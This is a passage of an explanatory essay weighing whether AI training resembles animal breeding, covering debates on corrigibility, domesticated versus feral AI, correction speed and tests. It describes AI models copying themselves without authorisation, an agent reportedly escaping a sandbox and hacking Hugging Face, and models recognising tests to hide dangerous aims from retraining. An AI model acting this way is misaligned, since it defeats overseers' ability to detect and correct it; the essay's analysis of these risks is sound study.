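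But hand-reared wolves also bond with people, so domestication may have contributed little to this ability. In tests of eye contact at an Australian sanctuary, dingoes looked at people's faces more readily than wolves do, but for less time than pet dogs. Dingoes may have lost some of their ancestors' interest in people, or those ancestors may have left Asia before dogs there became as interested in people as pet dogs are today.

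Free-ranging dogs in towns and villages have kept more of their tameness. Bräuer and colleagues cite experiments in which free-ranging dogs in India followed a distant pointing gesture to hidden food much as Western pets do. Nobody breeds these dogs, but they live on human scraps, and people tend to feed the friendly ones and drive off or kill those that bite, so selection for tolerance has probably continued. This does not guarantee that every dog is safe. *Fatal stray dog attack in Russian Federation* describes camera footage of a stray dog's prolonged attack near Moscow on a 77-year-old man, who bled to death.

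Feral pigs, which are reputed to turn back into wild boar within months, do grow coarser hair and longer tusks, but much of this change does not require evolution. Farm boars would also have large tusks if farmers did not clip their teeth or slaughter them young. In North America, many feral pigs also have recent wild boar ancestors because hunters released boar there. Feral pigs also keep some domestic traits. They often have piebald coats, and those on the Galápagos Islands still had brains of domestic size after generations in the wild.

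Feral chickens on the Hawaiian island of Kauai descend partly from junglefowl that Polynesian settlers brought and partly from farm birds, many of which escaped during hurricanes in 1982 and 1992. The feral hens sit on their eggs and raise chicks, which commercial laying hens rarely do. Geneticists found that most of the genome regions that had changed under selection in the feral birds were not the ones that domestication had changed, so the birds were adapting to a new life and had not simply reversed the old changes. The most heavily altered breeds, such as broilers that can hardly walk, may never establish wild populations.

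Across these populations, the traits that last longest are those that do little harm in the wild or remain useful, such as a dog's attention to the people who feed it. Fear of people returns first, mostly because the animals lack early human contact. Selection thus produced a lasting inherited capacity for tameness that extends to strangers and everyday handling. It did not make dogs obey when no one is watching, and nobody could have tested for the rarest attacks before they happened. People compensate for these limits every day by socialising puppies, putting food out of reach and building fences.

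## Whether training an AI is more like breeding than like natural selection

The history of foxes, dogs and cattle is evidence about AI only if training an AI resembles breeding an animal. In both cases people decide what to reward, which is an important similarity. The resemblance is weaker in other respects. Trainers can make far more precise changes than breeders can, but they know less about what they are changing. Also, once a developer publishes a model, anyone can copy and alter it.

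Two arguments for comparing AI training to breeding have drawn detailed replies. Paul Christiano likens trainers to breeders because both choose which behaviour to reward. Boudry and Friederich make the comparison because trainers and breeders both decide which individuals get copied.

### Christiano's argument

Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* in response to Yudkowsky's list of dangers. His argument about breeding concerns friendliness and corrigibility. A corrigible agent accepts correction, retraining or shutdown without resisting. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

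1. People who train AI choose what to reward, as animal breeders do, whereas nobody chose what natural selection would favour in humans.
2. If breeders had selected humans for friendliness and corrigibility, humans would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour.
3. So the gap between human aims and reproductive success does not show that deliberate training fails.

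The conclusion removes one reason to expect training to fail, without giving a reason to expect it to succeed. Christiano supports premise 2 only by saying that it looks likely to him, and he warns readers that he mostly states his disagreements without arguing for them. Nobody has bred humans for friendliness, so the closest evidence comes from animals. The Siberian foxes support the part of the premise about friendliness. The evidence on corrigibility is thinner, because most animals that let people stop or confine them don't understand what is happening.

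One reader of Christiano's post suggested a reason to believe premise 2. A breeder can see docility or size in an animal and select for it directly, but inclusive fitness is not visible in this way. The reader also observed that people with a strong trait often regard it as a virtue. Altruists tend to want to become more altruistic, so humans bred for friendliness might try to become friendlier still, whereas hardly anyone tries to raise their inclusive fitness by donating to sperm banks. This is a casual observation, and the reader conceded that modern culture generally treats submissiveness, which is the closest to corrigibility of the traits the reader mentioned, as a fault.

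Trainers can also work on the problem Yudkowsky raised, that a wrong goal may fit the training signal in every case the training covers. They can look for cases where the intended goal and a likely substitute call for different actions, or where the AI seems to be unobserved, and train on those. Nothing in natural selection did this, so a participant in another forum discussion doubted that we can learn much from human evolution about how hard the problem is, although it does show that the problem exists. Training on chosen cases works only for substitutes the trainers have thought of, just as a dog breeder can stage only the provocations the breeder has thought of.

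### Finer control than a breeder has

The 2026 LessWrong post that imagined a superintelligent dog also compares breeding and AI training directly. Breeders and AI trainers both design the surroundings in which they judge the results. The post rejects the assumption that a model will pursue reward for its own sake in every situation, for the same reason that it does not judge dogs by their reproductive fitness. A model learns behaviour that suited its training tasks. That behaviour may not carry over to other tasks, as with the puppies that grew up in fields and feared people.

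According to the post, one of gradient descent's two advantages over breeding is precision. Gradient descent adjusts parameters individually, so it should be more efficient at removing an unwanted habit, such as the attacks on strangers that dog breeders try to eliminate.

The other advantage is that a language model can learn concepts from text. Yudkowsky has pointed out that human genes contain no representation of inclusive fitness, and that people needed thousands of years to work the idea out. The post adds that dog genes contain no concept of what people want from a companion. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, could define inclusive fitness and list the traits people might want in a better dog. Developers also write documents, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, partly to give a model a concept of the values they want it to have.

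A language model can have a concept without acting on it. Before its later training, it can imitate a hostile character as well as a kind one, even if it has memorised a full description of good conduct. The post argues that later training can connect concepts to behaviour, at least to a large extent. Its example is a model that recognises a distressed user's irrational belief and gently guides the person back towards reality. When such models fail, they most often endorse the belief, which the post attributes to developers also rewarding models that people enjoy using. If so, the training worked but its target was poorly chosen, much as breeders of flat-faced dogs succeeded in producing faces that buyers liked.

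The post also considers human learning, which resembles gradient descent more closely than breeding does, because a brain makes many small adjustments within one lifetime. But people cannot choose what their brains find rewarding, and bullying or cheating sometimes feels good. Training is more like breeding in this respect, because developers can choose what to reward.

| Process | What determines which behaviour succeeds | How the change happens |
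|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Survival and reproduction | Some variants leave more young |
| Selective breeding | The breeder's choice | Chosen parents leave young |
| Human learning | Largely inherited rewards | Many small changes in one brain |
| AI training | Developers and their graders | Many small changes in one network |

Precise control over a model's parameters does not guarantee precise control over its behaviour. The post acknowledges emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated tasks. Breeders also see changes in traits they did not select for, but these changes happen over generations, whereas a single round of training can alter a model's behaviour across many subjects. The post concludes that no comparison can replace experiments on AI systems.

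### Golden retrievers, chimpanzees and otters

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett thinks people choose comparisons to suit the conclusions they already hold. He cites a podcast in which Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, compared developing AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear off its keeper's face as an adult. Barnett asks why she did not choose a golden retriever. The chimpanzee comparison shows that a well-raised creature could become dangerous, but not that this is likely.

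Someone replied that golden retrievers are the more cherry-picked example, because people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species and needed a long time for each. Barnett answered that both comparisons have faults. He thinks the chimpanzee comparison has a serious weakness, because researchers don't generally breed chimpanzees for good behaviour, whereas developers do select AI systems for it. But he doesn't want people to switch to golden retrievers. He would prefer direct arguments about how AI works, and says that anyone who uses comparisons as evidence should first collect all the relevant cases.

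People never tried to domesticate most species, so the small number of domesticated species is a poor measure of how often breeding fails. Serious attempts are better evidence. The zebra and otter projects failed largely because the animals did not breed well enough in captivity. AI developers do not face this obstacle, since they can copy a model at will. When foxes, rats, mink, junglefowl and mice did breed, selection changed their responses to people within about a dozen generations. This record favors Christiano's side, but the list is short, and projects that fail early are less likely to be published.

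### Traits that nobody is watching

In an online discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the blogger Zack Davis asked how MIRI would answer Christiano's point about breeding. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee but not a technical researcher, replied on his own behalf. His main objection was that selection constrains only the traits it acts on.

Sabien uses the tiger as an example. Its prey confuse orange with green, so natural selection could make tigers hard for deer to see while leaving them bright orange to human eyes. He expects AI systems to respond similarly to researchers' tests, and to vary freely in whatever those tests miss. Two systems could pass the same tests even if one wanted what its developers wanted and the other pursued it only as a means to something else.

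Another reader pointed out that the tiger example seems reassuring at first. Natural selection hid tigers from their prey, and their odd colour did not interfere. Sabien's objection is alarming only if some of the unwatched traits matter. Davis mentioned a harmless one, that chatbots have led people to use "delve" more often. Sabien's other example, the breathing trouble of bulldogs and pugs, is stronger because the side effect harms the animal that breeders were trying to produce.

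Sabien also argued that breeders have an advantage because they start from a known mammal. A wolf's descendants vary in fairly predictable ways, and wolves cooperated with one another before anyone bred dogs. An AI system is much less familiar, so developers who see it behave well in a test can predict less about what it will do elsewhere.

Davis replied that the number of possible systems that would pass a test is a poor guide to which one training will produce. Suppose a network has to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8. Infinitely many rules fit those numbers, but "add 2" is far simpler than most. Gradient descent seems to favour such simple rules because many different parameter settings produce them, which makes them easier to find. Davis cites experiments in which separately trained networks were closely related. In one, researchers could move gradually from one trained network to another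 without passing through settings that performed badly. In another, networks trained on different data formed such similar representations that one could use another's without extra training.

Davis also thinks gradient descent looks like a better alignment method than breeding, because trainers can specify billions of examples of the behaviour they want. No one could breed a dog to speak perfect English, but developers have trained language models to write it. If the results of training were as unpredictable as Sabien suggests, it would be hard to explain why training models to be helpful works at all.

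Sabien accepted that the preference for simple rules is real, but not that it solves the problem. He thinks developers should have to show, as in computer security, that they have constrained every trait that matters, and he does not believe they know which data would do that. Another MIRI employee asked why the simplest rule that fits the data should be a safe one. Davis agreed that it might not be, and gave image classifiers as an example. Tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, often because the classifier relies on patterns that do help predict the label, but that people do not notice and its developers did not intend it to learn.

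Both sides accept that developers do not know how to specify everything they would want from a superintelligence, but disagree about how predictable training is when the data are well chosen. Breeders have the same difficulty when they choose a test, because a calf that is rigid with fear can score as docile.

Davis's account of how developers train language models also partly answers the point about the known mammal. Developers start with a network that imitates human writing, which people understand better than an arbitrary program, and later training penalises the model for moving too far from that starting point. This keeps the model close to familiar human behaviour, although human writing includes plenty of liars and villains. Davis expects this protection to weaken as developers rely less on imitation and more on rewards, because mistakes in the rewards will then have a greater effect.

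### Animals with few options

Another objection is that breeders have never dealt with an animal whose options suddenly multiplied. Technology multiplied humans' options, and one critic of the breeding comparison expects a similar change when an AI goes from answering questions to running technology of its own.

The critic also doubts that developers could test the change in advance. If they expanded an AI's powers gradually, it could wait until it had enough power to rebel, just as a rebellious general given one battalion at a time could wait until he had an army. Simulating the final situation would fail too, because the AI wouldn't believe it, just as a person wouldn't believe an experimenter who told them they ruled the galaxy.

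Christiano's premise 2 covers part of this change, since he expects the humans he imagines to remain friendly while using modern technology. But animals offer no evidence for this part of his premise, because neither foxes nor dogs have ever acquired a new technology.

Pope, the critic of the sharp left turn, rejects the human example. He argues that each person today learns from birth in the modern world, so ancient and modern humans are more like two separate training runs than one system before and after its release. A defender of the comparison with evolution responds that genes are the most fixed part of a person, just as parameters are largely fixed after training, and that earlier conditions shaped genes almost entirely.

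Pope describes the mechanism more accurately in this exchange. A network's parameters store what it has learned, as the connections in a brain do, while genes mostly determine what kind of learner a person starts as. This difference makes humans a weaker precedent for AI going wrong, but it doesn't provide a precedent for AI going right when its options expand.

### Domesticated and feral AI

Christiano discusses how people train a system, while Boudry and Friederich discuss what happens over many generations of systems, as some multiply and others disappear. They were answering Hendrycks, who expects companies and governments to adopt whichever AI agents best help them compete with their rivals, and to let those agents make more and more decisions. He thinks the agents that win this competition will tend to be deceptive and hungry for power.

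Boudry and Friederich reply that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. AI would become feral if it copied itself without human supervision, as computer viruses do, but it was still domesticated when they wrote. GPT-5, for example, exists because people built it and decided to release it, not because GPT-4 competed with other models in the wild.

Boudry and Friederich add that AI development lacks several features of ordinary natural selection. Most animals inherit small, random changes from one or two parents. AI companies borrow ideas from one another, sometimes redesign a system from scratch, and can partly predict what a change will do. But Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that people do the selecting. Even if every variation were random, people could still keep the cooperative systems and discard the selfish ones.

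Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", both because an army may select AI systems for lethality and because developers may make mistakes. Developers understand little of what happens inside a network, and Boudry and Friederich compare them to breeders before modern genetics, who sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident. Those breeders selected with a purpose rather than blindly, but still got harmful results they didn't expect.

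Boudry and Friederich point out that flying and nuclear power became safer even though companies and countries competed over them. Passengers avoid airlines that seem dangerous, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They accept that AI is harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and engineers understand it less well than they understand a reactor.

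Animal breeding also suggests that competition between AI companies is more likely to improve safety where the customers who choose a system would also bear the harm. Airline passengers choose the airline and would die in a crash, so their choices reward safety. Buyers of flat-faced dogs choose them for their faces, but the dogs bear most of the suffering, and decades of competition between breeders did not correct this.

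If humans lost control of AI reproduction, blind selection would not necessarily return, because an advanced AI might plan its successors with more foresight than any breeder has had. That would avoid the process Hendrycks describes, but it would protect people only if the AI planned with their interests in mind.

AI systems already help to design their successors. In the model presented in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), people decide which lineages receive computing resources, at least at first, while the programs determine what kinds of descendants they produce. Breeders similarly choose which animals reproduce, but an AI, unlike a fox, could design its successors with a goal in mind.

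### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, have since challenged this reassuring use of domestication. *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution* distinguishes two ways in which AI could evolve. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment without human control. These scenarios correspond closely to domesticated and feral AI.

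Tierra is an early example of the ecosystem scenario. In this simulation, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and nobody decides which should win. Boudry explains in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that such simulations have produced parasites, deception and evolutionary arms races, though only inside sealed computer environments.

A system can also fall between the two scenarios. *Real-World Robot Evolution* classifies evolving robots by whether people help with selection and whether they help with reproduction. The same division works for animals and software:

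| | People set what succeeds | People do not set what succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| People make the copies | Commercial language models | Robots that people build and then leave to compete |
| Copying needs no human help | Farm foxes, the Darwin Gödel Machine | Feral pigs, Tierra |

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a program that improves AI coding agents. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result on programming problems. Agents that do well are more likely to become parents of further versions. Müller and colleagues think that techniques like this are moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees, because people wrote the tests that determine which agents reproduce.

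Boudry is right that this is still breeding, but with less supervision. A person who scores foxes may notice that the friendliest one is also going lame. An automatic score measures only what its designers included, so any side effect can spread until someone looks. The breeders who compared individual hens by survival made a similar mistake, and corrected it only when they began to compare whole cages.

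### Many selectors

Müller and colleagues also object that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters are public. Anyone with suitable computers can then copy and modify these models, and the developer cannot recall them. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like an ecosystem than a farm, because companies, hobbyists, customers and criminals all influence which versions spread.

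Boudry answers that selection isn't blind just because many people choose for different reasons. Medieval crops and dogs also came from thousands of uncoordinated breeders, many of whom did not realise they were changing anything. The history supports him here, and Alvarez Tostado Reyes and colleagues find that Darwin gave unconscious selection a fundamental role in domestication. Boudry adds that a variety of breeders makes AI less likely to converge on a single selfish type, just as people bred dogs in many directions.

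Having many selectors prevents convergence only on traits they disagree about. Dogs differ enormously in size and shape, but nearly all tolerate people because nearly every keeper wanted that. If most AI users want a system that agrees with them, thousands of independent choices could produce flattery as reliably as one company could.

Selection also continues after a developer finishes a model. A company may choose its most docile version, but Müller and colleagues expect social platforms to favour versions that hold people's attention, and attackers to favour versions that are good at breaking into computers. These later choices could undo the company's selection for docility. Boudry accepts that this could do serious harm, but classes it with the harm done by tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be addictive. The cause would be people pursuing profit or power, and calling the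 AI "selfish" would not help explain it.

This settles what to call the process but is little reassurance. Christiano's argument requires someone to keep selecting for friendliness and corrigibility. If later users select for something else, the system is still domesticated in Boudry's sense, but breeding no longer gives any reason to expect it to be friendly. The dispute also leaves out what Darwin called unconscious selection, which falls between deliberate and blind selection. For example, the people running a platform might keep whichever version holds attention longest without asking why it does. They would be selecting versions without choosing the trait that spreads. This kind of selection involves little of the foresight that made breeding seem a hopeful comparison.

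### If AI systems escaped control

Both sides agree that feral AI would be dangerous, and Boudry thinks it will probably appear eventually, through an accident or a deliberate release. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, think it is closer. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which the systems exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They accept that evolution did not produce these abilities. But copying is one requirement for evolution, and selection could begin if the copies varied in ways that their own copies inherited.

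Feral animals keep many domestic traits, and an exact copy of a runaway model would keep all of its trained behaviour. Whether that behaviour lasts depends on how quickly copies change and which of them survive. Feral dogs might take a century to pass through 50 generations, while software could do so in far less time.

Attempts to remove feral AI could also make it harder to remove. Antibiotics leave behind the bacteria that resist them, and Müller and colleagues expect incomplete controls on AI to leave behind the copies that best evade them. They propose complete, central human control over AI reproduction, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Open-weight releases are hard to reconcile with that proposal.

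Boudry accepts the comparison with antibiotics but expects a lasting contest, not a catastrophe. Computer viruses and the programs that detect them have competed for decades without either side winning permanently, and he expects well-behaved AI systems to help hunt down feral ones. But computer viruses are an imperfect guide because they have mostly depended on human programmers for new abilities.

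Regulators would need to recognise when a system is leaving human control, but there is no sharp boundary between the breeder and ecosystem scenarios. Rana and Singh (2026) therefore propose measurable limits in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. Their assessment would examine both the model's own abilities and the whole system in which it operates, to find out whether that system has acquired the properties needed to evolve. A model that cannot copy itself might still be part of a larger system that copies it, varies it and keeps the versions that spread best.

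## Whether breeding answers the worry that AI will outpace its makers

A breeder who selects for the right trait can still be too slow. The worry about speed depends on whether the outer optimizer can notice and correct a fault before the agent gains an important new ability. If correction takes much longer, the agent may gain several such abilities while the fault remains.

### Two times compared

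The breeder's equation gives a rough estimate of how long selection takes to correct a fault in animals and humans. We count a fault as corrected once selection has moved the population's average by one standard deviation, and we assume a heritability of 0.35 throughout.

If natural selection acted on human desires at 0.13, the median intensity for wild species, the average would move by 0.046 standard deviations per generation, as in the example of feral animals. A full standard deviation would take 22 generations, or about 550 years. As an example of how long humans need to gain an important ability, 66 years passed between the first powered flight in 1903 and the Moon landing in 1969.

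For the foxes, the equation predicted a change of about half a standard deviation a year, so a correction would take two years. At the slower rates implied by the shares of elite foxes, it would take 4 to 24 years. In more than 60 years of breeding, the foxes have gained no ability that threatens their keepers' control.

If someone bred humans for docility, each generation would take 25 years. Even if the breeder kept half of the people as parents, each couple would have to raise four children to keep the population steady. Average docility would rise by 0.80 × 0.35 = 0.28 standard deviations per generation, so a correction of one standard deviation would take about 90 years.

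The organisation METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length doubles about every 3.5 months for recent models, twice as fast as METR first estimated, though the change could be an artefact. We can treat one doubling as an important gain and assume that developers need a month to notice a fault and another month to remove it by further training. If the fault comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, where a model learns to predict text, they may have to repeat the whole run. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest runs, which would bring the correction time to about five months.

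| Outer optimizer and agent | Time to correct a fault | Time to gain an important ability | Gain time ÷ correction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection and humans | 550 years | 66 years | 0.1 |
| Breeders and foxes | 2–24 years | Over 60 years | Over 2.5 |
| Imagined breeders and humans | 90 years | 66 years | 0.7 |
| Developers and AI, fault in later training | 2 months | 3.5 months | 1.8 |
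| Developers and AI, fault in pretraining | 5 months | 3.5 months | 0.7 |

A ratio above 1 means correction comes first. A Moon landing and a doubling of task length are different kinds of gain, and the AI correction times are assumptions, so the comparison is only illustrative and small differences between the ratios mean nothing.

The human takeoff Yudkowsky describes lasted about 50,000 years, or 2,000 generations, which is enough time for steady selection to transform a trait, contrary to the common impression that natural selection was simply too slow for humans. But until contraception spread, people who wanted sex and did not care about reproductive success still had children, so there was almost no selection for caring about it. Contraception has been common for perhaps three generations, enough for selection to shift desires by about 0.14 standard deviations.

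Foxes are easy to correct mainly because their abilities stay about the same. Even a breeder with foresight would have been too slow to wait for faults to appear in humans and then correct them. The breeder would have had to instil docility in advance and rely on it to last through each new technology.

AI developers work much faster than natural selection or a breeder, but their agents also change faster. If ability doubles every *d* months and correction takes *c* months, ability grows by a factor of 2^(c/d) during the correction. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the length of tasks an agent can complete grows 1.5 times during a two-month correction and 2.7 times during a five-month one. If nobody notices the fault for a year, task length grows about elevenfold. The time needed to notice a fault therefore matters more than the time needed to retrain.

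### Why the human leap was so large

Pope argues that the speed of the human leap came from a peculiarity of evolution that AI training does not share. Each animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning disappears when it dies. Only genes pass to the next generation, and natural selection changes them slightly. Human culture partly removed this bottleneck by letting people pass on what they had learned.

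Pope uses cautious numbers to show how much learning had been lost with each generation. If a brain updates itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection makes one. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns enters its culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. On this account, the leap came when the fast learning that brains had long been doing began to accumulate across generations, and it did not require a sudden improvement in brains.

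AI developers have no comparable reserve of wasted learning. They use most of their computing power to train one large network rather than millions of small ones that they then delete. Each new model starts largely from scratch, but it uses much more computing power than the last. If every run uses *k* times as much as the one before, all the earlier runs together used only 1/(*k* − 1) as much as the current one. With *k* = 5, perfectly reusing all the earlier training would be equivalent to adding just a quarter to the current run's computing power.

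Pope says that to repeat the human leap by the same mechanism, a developer would have to build a learner inside the training process whose rewards don't refer to human values, then give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process and let it run unsupervised. He considers this a terrible design even for someone who cares only about ability.

This is a strong reply to the use of human history as evidence, because if the human leap had a specific cause that AI development lacks, the leap gives no reason to expect another. But AI may improve suddenly in other ways. Pope suggests that AI systems could speed up AI research or seek out training data that gives them new abilities. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the human leap and easier to study in advance.

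A critic answered that both routes closely resemble culture, since people also work out how to teach others and create teaching material. Pope considered the resemblance low for AI research and moderate for the search for data. He added that the right test was whether the same causes would produce the same failure, not how close the resemblance was. He also pointed out that a fast takeoff, unlike a sharp left turn, can happen without a failure of alignment.

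Pope argues that alignment would survive a fast takeoff by listing alignment techniques and recent advances in ability, and expects none of the advances to interfere catastrophically with any of the techniques. For example, training on human ratings should still work after researchers find a better way to divide computing power between network size and data. This is reasonable evidence about the kind of advances human researchers were making in 2023, but weaker evidence about systems that can recognise the methods people use to align them.

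AI already contributes to AI research. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, starts from a report that contributors at Anthropic merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. He infers, under standard economic assumptions, that coding agents alone more than double what an individual researcher there can achieve. Pope expected progress to accelerate sharply around the time that AI contributions overtake human ones.

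### Breeding run by the ablest friendly humans

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano claims that humans bred for friendliness would probably be friendly today. He adds that if the smartest of the currently friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, it would plausibly break down only at a level "very far beyond current human abilities".

The breeders in this scenario come from the population they are breeding. As each generation becomes more intelligent, so do the people who judge the next one, so the gap in intelligence between the breeders and those they breed stays small. This did not happen with foxes or dogs. The equivalent for AI would be using models that people already trust to help examine their successors. Christiano's post supports this reading, since he is most optimistic about training in which the source of rewards gets smarter along with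 the agent.

Several of Christiano's other disagreements with Yudkowsky support the claim. Developers can keep training a system as it gradually gets smarter, so they don't have to rely on good behaviour surviving one enormous jump. A model that hides its abilities would do badly in training, because training rewards impressive work. Researchers can also study deception in weaker models before it becomes dangerous. Christiano also expects that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will greatly speed up alignment work too.

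If AI shortens both times by the same factor, the ratio between them does not change. But parts of correction may depend on people, who have to agree on what counts as a fault and decide whether to trust a repair. Suppose these judgements take up one month of the two-month correction, and AI makes all other research ten times faster. The gain time falls from 3.5 months to 0.35, while the correction time falls only from 2 months to 1.1. The ratio drops from 1.8 to 0.3, so correction no longer finishes first. Christiano's hope therefore depends on how much of this judgement people can safely hand over to AI.

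Handing over the breeding creates another risk, because a breeder who only seems friendly will help choose the next breeders. Suppose each generation had a 2 per cent chance of letting through a serious error of this kind, which later generations could not repair. The chance of avoiding one for 30 generations would be 0.98³⁰, or about 55 per cent. With human generations, the breeders would at least have decades to find mistakes, but successive AI models may be only months apart. Christiano accepts that there may be little time between weak AI systems and very strong ones.

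He also presents his claim as tentative. It gives a reason to think careful selection could keep working once AI exceeds human ability, but no evidence from animals supports or contradicts it.

### Selecting for intelligence

No breeder has produced an animal that could outthink its breeder, though some have selected for limited kinds of learning. From the 1920s, the psychologist Robert Tryon bred one line of rats that made few errors in a maze and another that made many. After about seven generations, the two lines' error counts barely overlapped, but later tests found that the rats bred to make few errors were not generally better at learning. Breeding also made working dogs easier to train, but they still cannot reason about the breeding programme.

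Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with domestication fails here. Their argument, as presented in a figure published by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, is that breeders selected traits that left people in control of reproduction, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may erode human control. In a passage quoted by Boudry, they write that this selection risks "closing the very gap that enables human control". They add that harm does not require intelligence above the human level, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

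The contrast with animal breeding is slightly overstated, because breeders selected for docility, which increased their control. Developers similarly train AI systems to follow instructions. But they also have strong reasons to keep increasing ability, and the question is how much those gains make control harder.

Boudry responds to this worry with the example of chess programs, which developers have selected for better play for decades. The programs now far surpass the best grandmasters but are no harder to control. In his view, cognitive ability does not bring with it a desire for dominance or self-preservation. Such a desire appears only if someone programs it or if it evolves through thousands of generations of blind selection.

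The formula for selection on several traits, R = Gβ, shows what the two sides would need to measure. If ability and docility were equally heritable but had a genetic correlation of −0.5, docility would decline unless selection for it were at least half as strong as selection for ability. If the correlation were zero, as the chess programs suggest, any selection for docility would increase it. AI systems have no genes, but developers face the same question of how much effort they must put into control to keep it from declining as ability grows. Nobody has a reliable figure, and it may differ between kinds of ability.

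Chess is a poor guide because a chess program deals only with the board and can become unbeatable without learning anything about operators, computers or shutdown. An AI agent that writes software has to understand all three. Even if its motives stayed the same, people would find it harder to check its work and to contain it if something went wrong. Boudry's example addresses the fear that intelligence creates a wish to escape, but not the concern that people would be less able to notice and correct faults in a more intelligent system.

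His account of deception also suggests that bad behaviour can come from imitation, as well as from programming and blind selection. He argues that language models produce deceptive text because they learned from people who deceive, and that a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will continue the story. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, calls this only the appearance of deception, because the model has no interests that its lies could serve. He distinguishes the drives of evolved creatures, which persist across situations, from the narrow targets programmers give software. But he accepts that an AI that mimics deceptive humans can be worrying enough.

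One of his readers objected that AI agents already pursue goals over about an hour, and that this span is growing quickly. Another described an incident in which an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By that reader's account, the agent needed no malice, only skill at finding a path to its target. If so, a narrow target can be enough to make an agent evade control when it is able to and doing so helps it reach the target.

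### A designer who is still surprised

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, uses a story to test how much foresight can achieve. He told it in response to the objection that evolution produces only the settings from which minds learn and doesn't produce minds directly. Byrnes accepts the objection and replaces natural selection with an intelligent designer called Ev.

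In a thought experiment set about 100,000 years ago, Ev wants to create humans with high inclusive fitness. She designs a brain that learns during life and gives it innate drives, such as pain to discourage injury and a liking for sweetness to encourage eating sugary food. She tests her humans on the African savannah, adjusts the design until it works, then leaves them alone for 100,000 years.

A hypothetical designer who gave humans their drives would be surprised by modern humans. She could not have predicted in any detail that they would care about tattoos, astrology and walking under ladders. They satisfy a drive to explore by playing video games indoors, and a taste for sugar with fizzy drinks. Some also dislike the drives she gave them, and take drugs to reduce their appetite or improve their attention.

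In the comparison, Ev stands for AI programmers, learning during life for AI training, and adult humans for the finished systems. Pope's objection that ancient and modern humans are separate training runs doesn't apply to the story, because Byrnes treats each life as a run and asks how well the designer can predict the result. Unlike natural selection, Ev also has a goal, understands her design and can test it.

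The story shows convincingly that good intentions and testing under familiar conditions are not enough when an agent can invent new conditions. It is weaker as an objection to the comparison with breeding, because Ev stops watching, whereas a breeder would see the first signs of trouble and select against them. If Ev checked on humanity once a generation, she would have 4,000 chances to intervene.

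Those chances would be useful only if Ev could still make changes. Early humans could hardly have resisted her, but people who can alter their own appetites might object to someone else altering their children's. The imagined breeder of humans avoids this problem by selecting for corrigibility from the beginning. Ev never tried to make her humans accept correction, so we cannot learn from the story whether she could have succeeded.

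Byrnes expects that some AI systems will eventually act and invent technology without detailed human knowledge or approval, as Ev's humans do. Christiano imagines that careful oversight continues throughout. Much of their disagreement about foresight is therefore about whether developers will keep watching and still understand what they see.

### When the agent understands the test

A Siberian fox could not know that its reaction to a human hand would decide whether it bred. Dogs behave differently when someone is watching, though they do not understand selection. But an AI system could learn from ordinary text that developers test models, what they look for, and what they do with models that fail.

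A simplified case illustrates the effect on selection. Suppose developers make 1,000 variants of a model, of which 900 are sound and 100 have a dangerous aim. Of the dangerous variants, 20 recognise the test and behave well during it. The test catches 90 per cent of the other 80.

| | Sound | Dangerous, do not recognise the test | Dangerous, recognise the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 900 | 80 | 20 |
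| After one test | 900 | 8 | 20 |
| After two tests | 900 | 1 | 20 |

The first test reduces the dangerous share from 10 per cent to 3 per cent. The second reduces it only to 2.3 per cent, and about 95 per cent of the dangerous variants that remain are ones the test cannot detect. Real developers do not usually choose among a thousand variants, but training on failures creates a similar ambiguity. An adjustment that improves the test score might have weakened the dangerous aim, or it might have made the model better at recognising tests.

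Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that an intelligent agent could hide its selfishness to survive selection. They agree that a selfish agent that understood its situation would try to subvert its own domestication. But they argue that the objection risks being circular, since it explains how selfishness survives by assuming that the agent is already selfish. For natural selection to build up selfishness, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without provoking the designers to select against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this.

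Boudry and Friederich's reply counters the claim that selection among AI systems will create selfishness. It doesn't remove the wider danger, because an agent does not have to be selfish to hide its aims. A model that cared only about winning legal cases, or about animal welfare, would have a reason to conceal this if it expected retraining to change it. Training could produce such an aim by accident, even if the model had no selfish ancestors. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that, at some level of ability, systems with very different motives would all do well in training, because doing well preserves their influence. Boudry and Friederich say that their argument does not rule out catastrophes of this kind, which fall outside their subject.

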